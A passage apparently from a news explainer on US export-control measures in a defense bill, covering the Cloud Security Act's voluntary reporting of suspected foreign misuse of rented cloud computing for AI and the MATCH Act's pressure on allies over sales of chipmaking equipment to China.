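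Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, had proposed a milder measure in June. Their Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report to Commerce any suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Gottheimer said China should not be able to get around export controls "by simply renting what they can't buy." These reports could be useful for small rentals that fall below any licensing threshold, but a cloud company might have no reason to suspect a military customer that rents through an ordinary-looking contractor.

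The third export-control measure in the defense bill, the MATCH Act, would press American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China, though McGuire said negotiators had softened it.
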